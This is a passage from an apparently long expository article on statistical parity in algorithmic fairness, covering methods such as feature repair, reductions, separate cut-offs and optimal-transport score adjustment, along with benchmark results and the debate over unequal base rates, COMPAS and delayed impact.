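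But reweighing does not change the selection rates when a feature identifies qualified people perfectly. If every qualified applicant has a certificate and nobody else does, a program that selects certificate holders makes no mistakes, whatever the weights. Its selection rates are still 50% and 30%, so equal base rates in the training data do not guarantee equal selection rates.

### Repairing the features

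Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, changed the features instead. They first proposed a way for an auditor to check, from the features alone, that no decision rule based on them would violate the four-fifths rule. The check depends on how well a program can guess people's groups from those features.

They measure the guesses by the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates in the two groups. If an observer sees only the decisions and guesses group 1 for everyone selected and group 2 for everyone rejected, the balanced error rate is 50% minus half the gap in selection rates. In the running example, that is 42.5%.

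Let β be the selection rate of group 2. If the impact ratio is 0.8 or less, group 1's rate is at least 1.25β, so the gap is at least β/4 and the balanced error is at most

½ − β/8

With β at 25%, this is 46.9%. If a rule fails the four-fifths test, its decisions can be used to guess people's groups with a balanced error of 46.9% or less. The rule uses only the features, so the features must allow a guess at least this good. If even the best possible program for guessing groups from the features has a higher error, no rule that selects 25% of group 2 can fail the test. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) extends the theorem to other thresholds. With a minimum ratio of 0.9, the error would have to exceed 48.6% to guarantee that no such rule fails.

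The certificate covers only rules that select enough people from group 2. If the best program has a balanced error of 48%, no rule can produce a gap of more than 4 points. Any rule that selects more than 16% of group 2 will then pass, but a rule that selects 2% of group 2 and 6% of group 1 would fail, with an impact ratio of one third. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that their bound becomes useless as β approaches zero. An auditor also never knows whether another program could have guessed people's groups more accurately.

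When the features fail this test, Feldman and colleagues repair them. For each numerical feature, they find each person's percentile within that person's group, look up the value at that percentile in every group, and replace the person's value with the median of these values. In their invented example, women's test scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman who scores 750 and a man who scores 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both receive 625, the midpoint of the two scores. After the repair, both groups have an average of 475 and a standard deviation of 75.

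The repair preserves everyone's rank within their own group, so an employer can still choose the strongest applicants from each group. A partial repair moves values only part of the way. If it moved them halfway, the woman would have 687.5 and the man 562.5.

The proof that the repair makes groups indistinguishable applies to a single feature. With several features, Feldman and colleagues repair each one separately, so the groups can still differ in how the features combine. Suppose half of each group has high test scores and half has long experience. In group 1 these are the same people, while in group 2 nobody has both. Each feature already has the same distribution in both groups, so the repair changes nothing. A rule that requires both then selects half of group 1 and nobody from group 2.

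The employer also has to know a new applicant's group to repair their features. This makes the method similar to race-norming, and Feldman and colleagues mention that it resembles selection practices that have come under legal scrutiny. The software toolkit AIF360 includes a version of the repair. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on such tools, notes that this version accepts only protected attributes with two values. It also wrongly describes the method as changing people's labels, when it changes only their features.

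Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, had a program learn new features. It assigns each person to one of several categories, with a probability for each category. Training rewards the program for keeping useful information about people and their outcomes, and penalizes it if the share of people assigned to any category differs between groups. If the shares are exactly equal, every later decision that uses only the category satisfies statistical parity. One organisation could therefore prepare the data and let others use them for several purposes. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) develops the idea by training two programs against each other, one of which learns to recover people's groups from the new features.

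### Adjusting the costs of mistakes during training

In reweighing, the programmer sets the weights once, without checking whether the resulting predictor is fair. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that repeatedly trains a predictor, checks its selection rates and adjusts the weights. Each round is an ordinary weighted classification problem, so the method works with most existing learning programs.

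The weights come from the penalties for selecting and rejecting people. A mistake starts with a penalty of 1 and a correct decision with a penalty of 0. The method then raises the penalty for selecting someone from a group whose selection rate is too high, and lowers it for selecting someone from the other group. The increase and decrease must cancel out when weighted by the groups' shares of the population. In the running example, an increase of 0.2 for group 1 requires a decrease of 0.3 for group 2, because 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4 × 0.3.

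| | Cost of selecting | Cost of rejecting | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, qualified | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Group 1, unqualified | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Group 2, qualified | −0.3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Group 2, unqualified | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

The weight is the difference between the two costs. These weights are close to the ones from reweighing, but they can keep changing. If the charge for group 1 rises above 1, rejecting a qualified member has a lower cost than selecting one, so the method trains the program to reject that person.

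The procedure goes as follows:

1. Train a predictor with the current weights.
2. Compare each group's selection rate with the overall rate.
3. Raise the charges for groups with rates that are too high and lower them for the others.
4. Repeat until neither the predictors nor the charges can improve much.

The final predictor chooses one of the trained predictors at random for each applicant. If one favours group 1 by 4 points and another favours group 2 by 4 points, using each half the time produces no gap on average. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the resulting mixture is close to the most accurate random mixture that satisfies the constraint, if the learning program can solve each weighted problem. On new data, the remaining violation for a group usually shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the group's size in the training data.

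A drawback is that two identical applicants can receive different decisions. Agarwal and colleagues also offer a version that tries many penalties and keeps a single predictor. This means searching over one number when there are two groups but three when there are four, which they found required too much computation. According to *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026), the original method handles only yes-or-no predictions and usually one fairness criterion at a time. The paper extends it to predictions with more than two classes.

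The predictor does not need to know an applicant's group, but it may still use proxies for it. To see this, let q be the probability that an applicant is qualified. Selecting costs 1 − q plus the charge, on average, and rejecting costs q, so selecting is cheaper when

q > (1 + charge)/2

A program given applicants' groups selects members of group 1 whose probability is above 60% and members of group 2 whose probability is above 35%. A program given only their addresses applies the average charge for each district. Three quarters of northerners belong to group 1, so their average charge is 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. For southerners it is −0.11. The program therefore requires a probability of 54% from northerners and 44% from southerners. This helps members of group 1 who live in the south and hurts members of group 2 who live in the north.

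### Separate cut-offs

If the decision maker is allowed to use group membership, the simplest method is to keep the scores and choose a different cut-off for each group. Suppose the employer's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, and average 50 in group 1 and 45.8 in group 2. A single cut-off at 52.5 selects 40% of group 1 and 25% of group 2, as in the running example. To select 34% of each group, the employer would raise the cut-off to 54.1 for group 1 and lower it to 49.9 for group 2. The employer does not need to retrain the predictor or know who is qualified.

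Kamiran and Calders compared moving the cut-offs with changing some of a classifier's decisions at random, which lowers accuracy in proportion to how much it narrows the gap between groups. Moving the cut-offs lowers accuracy much less at first because it changes only the decisions the classifier was least certain about. The loss grows as the cut-offs move further apart.

They still considered the method unsuitable for their purposes. An applicant from group 1 with a score of 52 would lose a place that someone from group 2 with the same score would get, and a company might have to defend this in court. They also thought it contradictory to use the protected attribute in decisions that are not supposed to depend on it.

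However, achieving parity without using the attribute can mean selecting far fewer qualified people. In the earlier example, all qualified applicants hold a certificate and nobody else does. If the certificate is the only feature and the employer can't use group, the gap between the groups' selection rates is always one fifth of the gap between the rates for holders and non-holders. Exact parity therefore requires ignoring the certificate. Filling 340 places by lottery would select about 143 qualified people. An employer that can use group could achieve parity while selecting 204 qualified people from group 1 and all 120 from group 2, a total of 324.

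### Parity for scores

Many organisations want a score and prefer to make the final decision themselves. *Fair Regression* (Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, 2019) points out that practitioners often resist programs that recommend a yes or no, because they limit practitioners' autonomy. The designer of a score may not know what cut-off its users will choose, so equal selection rates at one cut-off are not enough.

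Their definition requires, for every group a and every possible cut-off z,

P(R ≥ z | A = a) = P(R ≥ z)

where R is the score. This is the same as independence between score and group, since the shares above every cut-off determine the whole distribution.

Equal average scores do not guarantee equal selection rates when the groups' spreads differ, and changing the cut-off can reverse which group has the higher rate. If four people in one group score 20, 40, 60 and 80, and four in another score 35, 45, 55 and 65, both groups average 50. A cut-off of 70 selects one person from the first group and none from the second, while a cut-off of 30 selects three from the first and all four from the second.

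| Cut-off | First group selected | Second group selected |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 75% | 100% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 70 | 25% | 0% |

A lenient user of this score would favour the second group and a strict user would favour the first.

Agarwal, Dudík and Wu achieve approximate parity by limiting the gap between each group's selection rate and the overall rate at every cut-off. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between two groups' rates at any cut-off. Here it is 0.25, while each group's rate is at most 0.125 from the overall rate.

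This tolerance is weaker than the one in Dwork and colleagues' definition. No score occurs in both groups, so the total variation distance is 1. The difference matters if someone uses the scores in an unusual way. An organisation that wanted people with scores from 30 to 70 would select half of the first group and all of the second, a gap of 50 percentage points. In general, the gap for a range of scores can be twice the largest gap for a single cut-off. At zero tolerance, the two definitions are equivalent.

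Agarwal and colleagues train a predictor of this kind by dividing the range of scores into a grid. At each grid point, whether someone's score should be at least that high is a yes-or-no question, so they can apply the method from the 2018 paper.

### Moving scores to a common distribution

In *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020) found a formula for the most accurate score that satisfies exact parity. The formula uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. The earthmover distance comes from the same field, but this formula measures each move by the square of its distance.

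The method starts from the best ordinary predictor, which may use the protected attribute, and adjusts each prediction in three steps:

1. Find the person's percentile within their own group.
2. Look up the score at that percentile in every group.
3. Average these scores, weighting each by its group's share of the population.

In symbols, a person in group a with original score r receives

new score = Σ P(A = b) × Q_b(F_a(r))

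where the sum runs over all groups b, F_a converts a score into a percentile in group a, and Q_b converts a percentile into a score in group b.

Chzhen and colleagues illustrate this with salaries. Suppose a company has the same 60–40 split as the running example, and the predicted salaries at the 90th percentile are $70,000 in group 1 and $60,000 in group 2. People at that percentile in either group then receive 0.6 × 70,000 + 0.4 × 60,000 = $66,000. Chzhen and colleagues discuss the extra money this might cost by comparing one person from each group, who would together earn $132,000 instead of $130,000. But the company has three members of group 1 for every two of group 2, so the total wage bill does not change, because three people lose $4,000 each for every two who gain $6,000 each.

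Feldman and colleagues' repair also uses percentiles, but it changes features and uses the median of the groups' values. Chzhen and colleagues change the final score and use a weighted average, which minimizes the squared error. A single cut-off on the new scores selects the same top share of every group, so it has the same effect as a separate cut-off for each group on the old scores.

The extra error is the average squared change in people's scores. For the employer with group averages of 50 and 45.8, every score in group 1 falls by 1.7 points and every score in group 2 rises by 2.5, so the average squared change is about 4.2. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) restates this result as follows: the extra error from exact parity equals the unfairness of the original predictor. Both are the average squared distance between the groups' original distributions and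 the common one.

Because of this equality, moving every score halfway leaves a quarter of the unfairness, measured in squared distance, and increases error by a quarter as much as full parity does. The gap in selection rates shrinks less. If the employer moves scores halfway and still fills 340 places with a single cut-off, the gap between the groups falls from 15 points to about 7.6, roughly half its original size.

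*Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) also describes the best fair predictor as the best ordinary predictor followed by a transport step. An organisation can therefore train an ordinary model first and adjust its scores later. The adjustment requires people's features and groups but not their true outcomes. Chzhen and colleagues add a tiny random number to each score to break ties, and prove that the largest gap at any cut-off is then, on average, at most 6/√(N + 1), where N is the number of people in the smallest group in the adjustment data. The bound holds for any original predictor, but it is loose, at 0.30 when N is 400 and 0.06 when N is 10,000.

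### Benchmark experiments

Researchers have tested most of these methods on US census income data, which cover 48,842 people. Kamiran and Calders trained programs on nine tenths of the data, tested them on the rest, and repeated this ten times. In a program that classified each person by the seven most similar people in the training data, duplicating and dropping borderline records reduced the gap between men and women from 17.9 percentage points to 0.1. In a decision tree, the same treatment reduced the gap from 16.5 points to 3.3 and accuracy from 86.1% to 84.3%. Reweighing kept accuracy high but generally gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and parity than massaging.

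A program that predicted a low income for everyone would be right 76.3% of the time and would satisfy statistical parity exactly. The decision tree had been almost 10 percentage points more accurate than this, so by losing 1.8 points it lost nearly a fifth of its advantage.

Feldman and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging the accuracy for people with high incomes and the accuracy for people with low incomes, so that predicting the same thing for everyone scores 50%. On the census data, a full repair lowered this measure from about 74% to 72%. However, they had removed all features with unordered categories, so the experiment did not test the repair on marital status or household relationship, which are strong proxies for sex. On German credit data on 1,000 people, with age as the protected attribute, a full repair lowered the measure from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than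 random guessing.

Feldman and colleagues also compared their method with the learned features of Zemel and colleagues on both datasets. For any given level of fairness, some partially repaired version of the data gave better accuracy. This is weak evidence for the repair itself, because their ordinary logistic regression was already fairer and more accurate than the one in the earlier experiments. They suggest this was due to a setting that gave equal weight to the two outcomes.

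Agarwal and colleagues compared several methods more directly in 2018. They used the census data, COMPAS records, US bar exam results and Dutch census data, training on three quarters of each dataset and testing on the rest. Most methods removed much of the gap with little loss of accuracy, although the loss was larger on the Dutch data. Reweighing often left a substantial gap. Adjusting the scores after training left no statistically detectable gap but sometimes produced more errors than their own method, which matched or outperformed the others. Every method used the protected attribute as a feature, so the experiment does not show how much accuracy their method would lose without it.

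For scores, Chzhen and colleagues tested their method on five datasets, splitting each 30 times into 70% for training and 30% for testing. The figures below are for random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. The gap is the largest difference between groups at any cut-off, in percentage points, and the extra error is the increase in mean squared error over an ordinary forest.

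| Prediction | Gap, ordinary forest | Gap, charges and discounts | Gap, transport | Extra error, charges and discounts | Extra error, transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime in US communities | 45 | 13 | 8 | 45% | 65% |
| Grades of US law students | 11 | 4 | 2 | 9% | 39% |
| Grades in a US youth survey | 55 | 7 | 3 | 18% | 27% |
| Final grades in two Portuguese schools | 45 | 7 | 2 | 8% | 16% |
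| First-semester grades at a university | 10 | 2 | 1 | 7% | 14% |

Transport had the smallest gap and the larger error in every row, so the table does not show which method is more accurate at the same gap. Chzhen and colleagues emphasize that the gap fell by a larger percentage than the error rose. That comparison is not very informative, because halving a gap of 2 points counts as a 50% improvement but makes little practical difference.

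Some of the gaps also look too small. The Portuguese data cover 649 students, so each test included about 195. Even if a method gave boys and girls the same distribution of scores, chance would typically produce a gap of at least 12 points in groups of this size. The reported gaps of 2 and 7 points may mean that the test data were not fully separate from the data used to make the adjustments.

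## 2016 to 2026: the objection from unequal base rates, and the replies

A decision maker who equalizes selection rates may have to turn away qualified people from one group and accept unqualified people from another. Hardt and colleagues made this objection in 2016, arguing that statistical parity can rule out even a perfectly accurate predictor. They also objected that the criterion permits careful selection in one group and careless selection in another.

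### Ruling out a perfect predictor

Suppose the employer in the running example has 420 places, one for each qualified applicant, and can identify every qualified person. It selects 300 people from group 1 and 120 from group 2, so the selection rates are 50% and 30%. The employer makes no mistakes, but it violates parity by 20 percentage points. To fill the same 420 places at equal rates, it would have to select 42% of each group, or 252 people from group 1 and 168 from group 2. Then 48 qualified people in group 1 would lose their places to 48 unqualified people in group 2.

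Hardt and colleagues think a perfect predictor can hardly be discriminatory, because it only represents what actually happens. If they are right, a criterion that rules out a perfect predictor must be wrong, at least as a general definition of fairness.

The effect of parity depends on the number of places, however. With only 300 places, parity gives 180 to group 1 and 120 to group 2, and the employer can fill them all with qualified people, so parity doesn't make the employer worse off. It still affects the applicants, because a qualified person in group 1 has a 60% chance of a place, while a qualified person in group 2 is certain of one.

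Dwork and colleagues had already made the objection about careless selection with their example of the self-fulfilling prophecy. Hardt and colleagues add that selection can be careless simply because a program has too little training data about one group.

They proposed an alternative, equalized odds, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates, as Cole's criterion did in 1973. A perfect predictor always satisfies both, since it selects all qualified people and no unqualified ones in every group.

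Equal opportunity also gives the decision maker a stronger reason to learn about a group it understands poorly. In the earlier example, an employer satisfied parity by selecting 68% of the qualified people in group 1 and choosing 136 members of group 2 at random, about 95 of them unqualified. Equal opportunity would require it to give qualified people in group 2 the same 68% chance, so it would have to choose 272 members at random, about 190 of them unqualified. Better information about group 2 would therefore prevent many more unqualified selections under equal opportunity than under parity.

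### The credit score study

Hardt and colleagues compared these criteria on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, covering four racial groups. They counted a person as defaulting if he or she fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the next 18 to 24 months. Their hypothetical lender profits from borrowers whose chance of default is below 18%, which means that lending to someone who defaults costs it about 4.6 times as much as refusing someone who would repay. The lender chooses the most profitable cut-offs that each criterion allows.

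| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable cut-off for each race | 100% |
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | 69.8% |

Parity costs the lender 30% of its profit, about four times as much as equal opportunity does. With a single cut-off, Black people who would not default find it much harder to get a loan than white or Asian people who would not default. Under parity, Black non-defaulters qualify more easily than the others.

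Equalized odds costs the lender money for a different reason. The scores predict default better among white people than among the other groups, but a lender that must have the same error rates in every group cannot use that extra accuracy. It has to treat every group as though its scores were only as informative as those of the group whose defaults are hardest to predict.

The study compares the criteria well but is a poor guide to what parity would cost a real lender. At a score of 620, a common cut-off for the best loan rates, 18% of people default on some account, but the chance of default on an individual new loan is only about 2%. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader measure partly because it shows the differences between the criteria more clearly. They also required exact parity, and allowing some difference in approval rates would reduce the cost.

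### Why parity conflicts with equalized odds

When base rates differ, a useful predictor cannot satisfy both statistical parity and equalized odds. The proof uses the formula for the selection rate as a weighted average. Let p₁ and p₂ be the groups' base rates. Under equalized odds, both groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and the same false positive rate (FPR), so their selection rates are

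group 1: TPR × p₁ + FPR × (1 − p₁)

group 2: TPR × p₂ + FPR × (1 − p₂)

Subtracting one from the other gives

gap in selection rates = (p₁ − p₂) × (TPR − FPR)

Parity requires this gap to be zero, so either the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. If TPR equals FPR, qualified and unqualified people have the same chance of selection, so the employer is no better at picking qualified people than a lottery would be. If the employer in the running example had a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 10% in both groups, the gap would be 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.1), or 12 percentage points.

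Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, illustrate the choice with a bank that decides which mortgage applications to examine further. A third of the 6,000 experienced workers who apply would repay on time, but only a tenth of the 2,000 young workers would. Each cell below gives the rate for experienced workers and then for young workers.

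| Criteria satisfied | True positive rate | False positive rate | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% | 43%, 34% |
| Parity and equal opportunity | 70%, 70% | 10%, 26% | 30%, 30% |
| Parity and equalized odds | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% |

Only the last rule satisfies both criteria, and it ignores everything the bank knows about its applicants.

Bargh and colleagues also show the conflict on a graph. For a fixed selection rate, a group's possible pairs of true and false positive rates lie on a straight line whose slope depends on its base rate. In the running example with 340 places, parity requires TPR = 0.68 − FPR in group 1 and TPR = 1.13 − 2.33 × FPR in group 2. The lines cross only where the true and false positive rates both equal the selection rate, 34%.

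Bargh and colleagues advise auditors who know only the selection rates to check whether base rates are likely to differ before interpreting a gap, because unequal selection rates can coexist with equal error rates.

### Why parity conflicts with calibration

Another family of criteria requires a prediction to mean the same thing in every group. Its general form, sufficiency, requires that among people with the same prediction, the same share are qualified in each group. Calibration, a stricter criterion for scores, also requires that share to match the score, so 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 are qualified in every group.

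Parity and sufficiency cannot both hold when base rates differ. Suppose they did, with a selection rate s in both groups. Let u be the share of selected people who are qualified and v the share of rejected people who are qualified. Sufficiency makes u and v the same in both groups, and each group's base rate is

base rate = u × s + v × (1 − s)

Every term on the right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal, which contradicts the assumption. The conflict arises even with a lottery. In the running example, half of the winners from group 1 would be qualified, but only 30% of those from group 2.

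However, parity is compatible with half of the requirement, which is that selected people in both groups be equally likely to succeed. When the employer has 300 places and perfect information, everyone it selects from either group is qualified. But 29% of the people it rejects from group 1 are also qualified, while none of those it rejects from group 2 are.

A calibrated score cannot come close to parity either. Its average in each group equals that group's base rate, so the averages here are 0.5 and 0.3. For a score between 0 and 1, a group's average score also equals its average selection rate over all cut-offs in that range. The groups' selection rates must therefore differ by at least 20 percentage points at some cut-off.

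Training a program on features that reveal nothing about people's groups does not solve the problem. Such features have the same distribution in every group, and according to *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026), this is incompatible with sufficiency when base rates differ.

These proofs do not show which criterion to give up, because equalized odds and calibration also conflict unless the predictor is perfect. This conflict was central to the 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the program's developer, replied that its scores were calibrated. Both claims could be true because the groups' recorded rates of reoffending differed.

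### How far approximate versions can coexist

Approximate versions of the criteria can hold at the same time if the decision maker accepts less accurate predictions. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) quantifies the loss of accuracy. The title refers to the paper's proof that when two groups' data differ, a model can satisfy any finite list of such criteria and still violate another one.

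Their limit on accuracy, which applies in each group, is

|TPR − FPR| ≤ (selection gap + error gap) / base-rate gap

The selection gap is the difference between the groups' selection rates. The error gap is the difference between their true positive rates (TPR) or between their false positive rates (FPR), whichever is larger. TPR − FPR measures how well the predictor separates qualified people from unqualified ones. It is 0 for a lottery and 1 for a perfect predictor.

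In the running example, if each gap can be at most 5 points, TPR − FPR can be at most 0.10/0.20, or 0.5. A rule with the following rates reaches this limit exactly.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 61% | 66% |
| False positive rate | 11% | 16% |
| Selection rate | 36% | 31% |
| Places | 216 | 124 |

About 262 of the 340 people selected would be qualified, compared with 282 under the employer's actual rule. The inequality only excludes rules more accurate than this one, so whether the employer could achieve these rates depends on what it knows about the applicants.

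The difference in base rates determines how serious the conflict is. If the base rates differed by 2 points instead of 20, the same tolerances would allow a perfect predictor. With a difference of 20 points, a perfect predictor requires the two gaps to add up to at least 20 points.

Matsui Smola and Smola tested several methods for learning fair features on two US income datasets and on COMPAS records. None exceeded the limit, as the theorem guarantees, and most were well below it. So these methods often lose more accuracy than the conflict between the criteria requires.

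### A lower bound on error

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that under exact parity, the error rates of the two groups must add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

If an employer selects 42% of a group in which 50% are qualified, it must reject at least 8% of the group by mistake. More generally, a group's error rate is at least the difference between its selection rate and its base rate. Under parity both groups have the same selection rate s, so

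error₁ + error₂ ≥ |p₁ − s| + |s − p₂| ≥ |p₁ − p₂|

In the running example, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 0.2, so at least one group must have an error rate of 10% or more. The employer with 420 places and perfect information reaches the minimum sum of 0.2. Under parity, it misclassifies 48 of the 600 people in group 1 (8%) and 48 of the 400 in group 2 (12%). If parity is required only within a tolerance of ε, the bound falls to 0.2 − ε by the same argument.

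The bound treats the groups equally whatever their sizes, so it is a poor guide to the total number of mistakes. The employer could make the fewest mistakes by selecting 50% of each group, which would produce none in group 1 and 80 in group 2. If group 2 made up only 1% of the applicants, a similar policy would produce mistakes about just 0.2% of all applicants. A company that reports only its overall error rate could therefore satisfy parity with little apparent loss of accuracy while making many mistakes about a minority.

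A predictor that is already inaccurate may satisfy the bound without any additional error. The employer in the running example already misclassifies 20% of group 1 and 19% of group 2, and these error rates add up to 39 percentage points. The theorem shows that a very accurate predictor cannot satisfy parity, but not that parity would make this employer less accurate.

Zhao and Gordon also have a result that favours parity. If the best decision rules for the two groups are similar, learning features with the same distribution in both groups helps bring the groups' error rates closer together.

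### Bail decisions in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated how much parity would reduce public safety. They used records of 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, and trained a program to predict, without using race, who would be arrested for a violent crime within two years. They compared several rules that each detained 30% of defendants, averaging the results over 100 random splits of the data into training and test sets.

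The safest rule detains everyone whose predicted risk is above a single cut-off, which includes 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. The safest rule that satisfies parity uses a separate cut-off for each race, so it releases some Black defendants with a higher predicted risk than some white defendants it detains. In the table, "low risk" means the safest rule would have released the person.

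| Criterion | Detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates given prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

For every 1,000 defendants, parity means detaining 51 low-risk people and releasing 51 higher-risk people in their place. The 9% is a relative increase, but the number of people involved can be roughly estimated. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives violent rearrest rates of 21% for Black defendants and 12% for white defendants in the county, which implies about 17% overall. At that rate, detaining people at random would release about 119 future violent offenders per 1,000 defendants, and the safest rule would release no more than that. An increase of 9% is therefore at most about 11 people per 1,000 defendants.

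The estimate uses arrests to measure crime, although arrests also depend on where the police patrol and whom they stop. It leaves out any long-term effects of detention on defendants and their communities. It also assumes that the county detains a fixed 30% of defendants, although Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention alternatives to detention, such as supervising people after release or giving them more social services.

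They also defend the single cut-off as a form of equality because it holds everyone to the same standard regardless of race. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* adds that equalizing measures such as false positive rates can make every group worse off. Suppose society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, so that the best cut-off is a risk of 25%. Raising the cut-off for one group would release people society would prefer to detain, and lowering it for another would detain people society would prefer to release.

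Parity can conflict with a single cut-off even when base rates are equal. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show this with simulated data on two groups that have the same average risk but different shares of people above the cut-off.

### Delayed effects of lending

Parity may not benefit a group that gets more loans because of it, since a loan that someone cannot repay leaves that person worse off. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models this with credit scores that rise when people repay and fall when they default.

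These invented figures show how the model works. Repaying raises a borrower's score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100, so a loan raises the score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. The bank profits only if the chance is above 80%. In the disadvantaged group, 20% of people have a 90% chance of repaying, another 20% have a 75% chance, and the remaining 60% have a 50% chance. The bank lends first to the people most likely to repay.

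| Share of the group that gets loans | Average change in score across the group |
|---|---|
| 20% | +7.0 |
| 40% | +9.5 |
| 70% | +2.0 |
| 80% | −0.5 |

A bank that cares only about profit lends to 20% of the disadvantaged group. If parity raises the share to 40%, the group gains. At 70%, its average score still rises, but by less than it would have without parity. Liu and colleagues call this relative harm. At 80% the average falls, which they call active harm. Parity could push the lending rate this high if the other group is much larger and has good credit, because the bank would then lose more by refusing that group's borrowers than by lending to more people in the disadvantaged group.

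Liu and colleagues prove that parity and equal opportunity can each lead to improvement, stagnation or decline, although in some cases parity causes a decline and equal opportunity does not. Under a mild assumption, a bank that only maximizes profit never lowers the group's average, in the example because it stops lending before loans become harmful to borrowers. Experiments with credit scores from 2003 agreed with the theory.

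Parity is less likely to do harm if the bank underestimates how well the group repays, because some of the people it would have refused are good borrowers. Such underestimates are therefore an argument for parity even when the aim is to improve people's credit.

The model covers a single round of lending and assumes that a refusal has no average effect on a person's score. Other models produce results more favourable to parity. Liu and colleagues cite work by Hu and Chen (2018) in which parity in a temporary labour market leads to a fair long-term equilibrium in the permanent one. They also suggest that a lender could directly maximize the disadvantaged group's average improvement, subject to a limit on lost profit. In the example, the bank would then lend to 40% of the group, if it could afford to. Parity would produce the same rate only if the bank also lent to 40% of the other group.

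### When the recorded outcomes are wrong

These objections assume that the records of who is qualified, who defaults or who reoffends are accurate. If the records are biased, a model that predicts them perfectly will still be wrong about some people.

Suppose that half of group 2 is qualified, as in group 1, but that prejudiced managers wrote the performance reviews on which the employer relies. The records identify only 120 of the 200 qualified people in group 2. A program that perfectly reproduces the records satisfies equalized odds when measured against them, even though it misses the other 80. A test for statistical parity would reveal a problem, because the program selects 50% of group 1 and 30% of group 2.

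Hardt and colleagues accept that measurements of the outcome may be biased, and they advise people to choose reliable ones. This is easier for some decisions than others, since whether someone repaid a loan is usually less open to dispute than whether a manager thought well of them. But repayment records can also mislead. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, discuss an example from the philosopher Reuben Binns in which lenders allow men more delays than women, so equally reliable men and women end up with different credit histories.

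This reply justifies exact parity only if bias in the records explains the whole difference between the groups. If the true base rates were 50% and 40%, half of the recorded difference would be real, and a perfect predictor would still violate parity.

Parity also does not identify which people were wrongly recorded as unqualified. In the example, selecting half of group 2 means adding 80 people to the 120 recorded as qualified. The employer has to choose them from 280 people with bad reviews, of whom 80 are really qualified. A random choice would find about 23 of those 80. The employer would do better if the biased reviews still ranked people correctly within group 2, or if it could find a fairer way to assess them.

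### When the differences are unjust

Other defenders of parity accept that the groups may really differ but deny that this justifies unequal treatment. In 2016 Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian argued that the choice between fairness criteria depends on beliefs that data cannot settle. They described two worldviews. Under "what you see is what you get", measurements such as test scores represent people's real abilities about equally well in every group. Under "we're all equal", the groups have the same distribution of abilities, so any large difference in the measurements must come from how people were measured.

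Hertweck and colleagues point out that the second worldview could mean either that groups have equal abilities today or only that they had equal potential at birth. Unequal schools, incomes and family connections can turn equal potential into unequal abilities. Hertweck and colleagues call this influence "life's bias" and distinguish it from measurement bias, which makes equal abilities look unequal.

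On this view, an employer could admit that group 2 has fewer qualified applicants and still have a reason to select at equal rates. Hertweck and colleagues' rule is to use parity if and only if the groups have equal potential and either the measurements are biased or life's bias has been unjust. The moral basis is that people are not responsible for things they did not choose, such as their schools or a biased test, and so should not lose opportunities because of them.

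Which differences are unjust depends on a theory of justice. Luck egalitarians think every inequality that people are not responsible for is unjust. John Rawls allowed inequalities that come from people's natural talents and motivation, if social class does not influence them and institutions do as much as possible for the worst off. Many existing inequalities are unjust under both theories, but some are unjust under only one. Some philosophers also think parents do nothing unjust by reading bedtime stories to their children, even if this gives the children an advantage and is more common in some cultures than others.

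Foulds and Pan make a related argument from intersectionality, the study of how disadvantages such as racism and sexism combine. They attribute differences between groups largely to such disadvantages, so they think a fair system should aim for similar outcomes instead of reproducing the differences. Like the rule above, this defence assumes that injustice explains most of the gap. That assumption is much more plausible for differences in education or wealth than for differences in, say, which applicants want to work at night.

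Hertweck and colleagues then reject their own rule, using two counterexamples. In the first, discrimination has forced one group to live near polluting factories, so its babies more often develop a severe congenital disorder. A therapy during pregnancy prevents the disorder but causes regular migraines, and doctors can predict perfectly which babies need the therapy. The difference between the groups is clearly unjust, but equal treatment rates would be absurd, because they would mean denying the therapy to someone who needs it or giving migraines to someone who does not.

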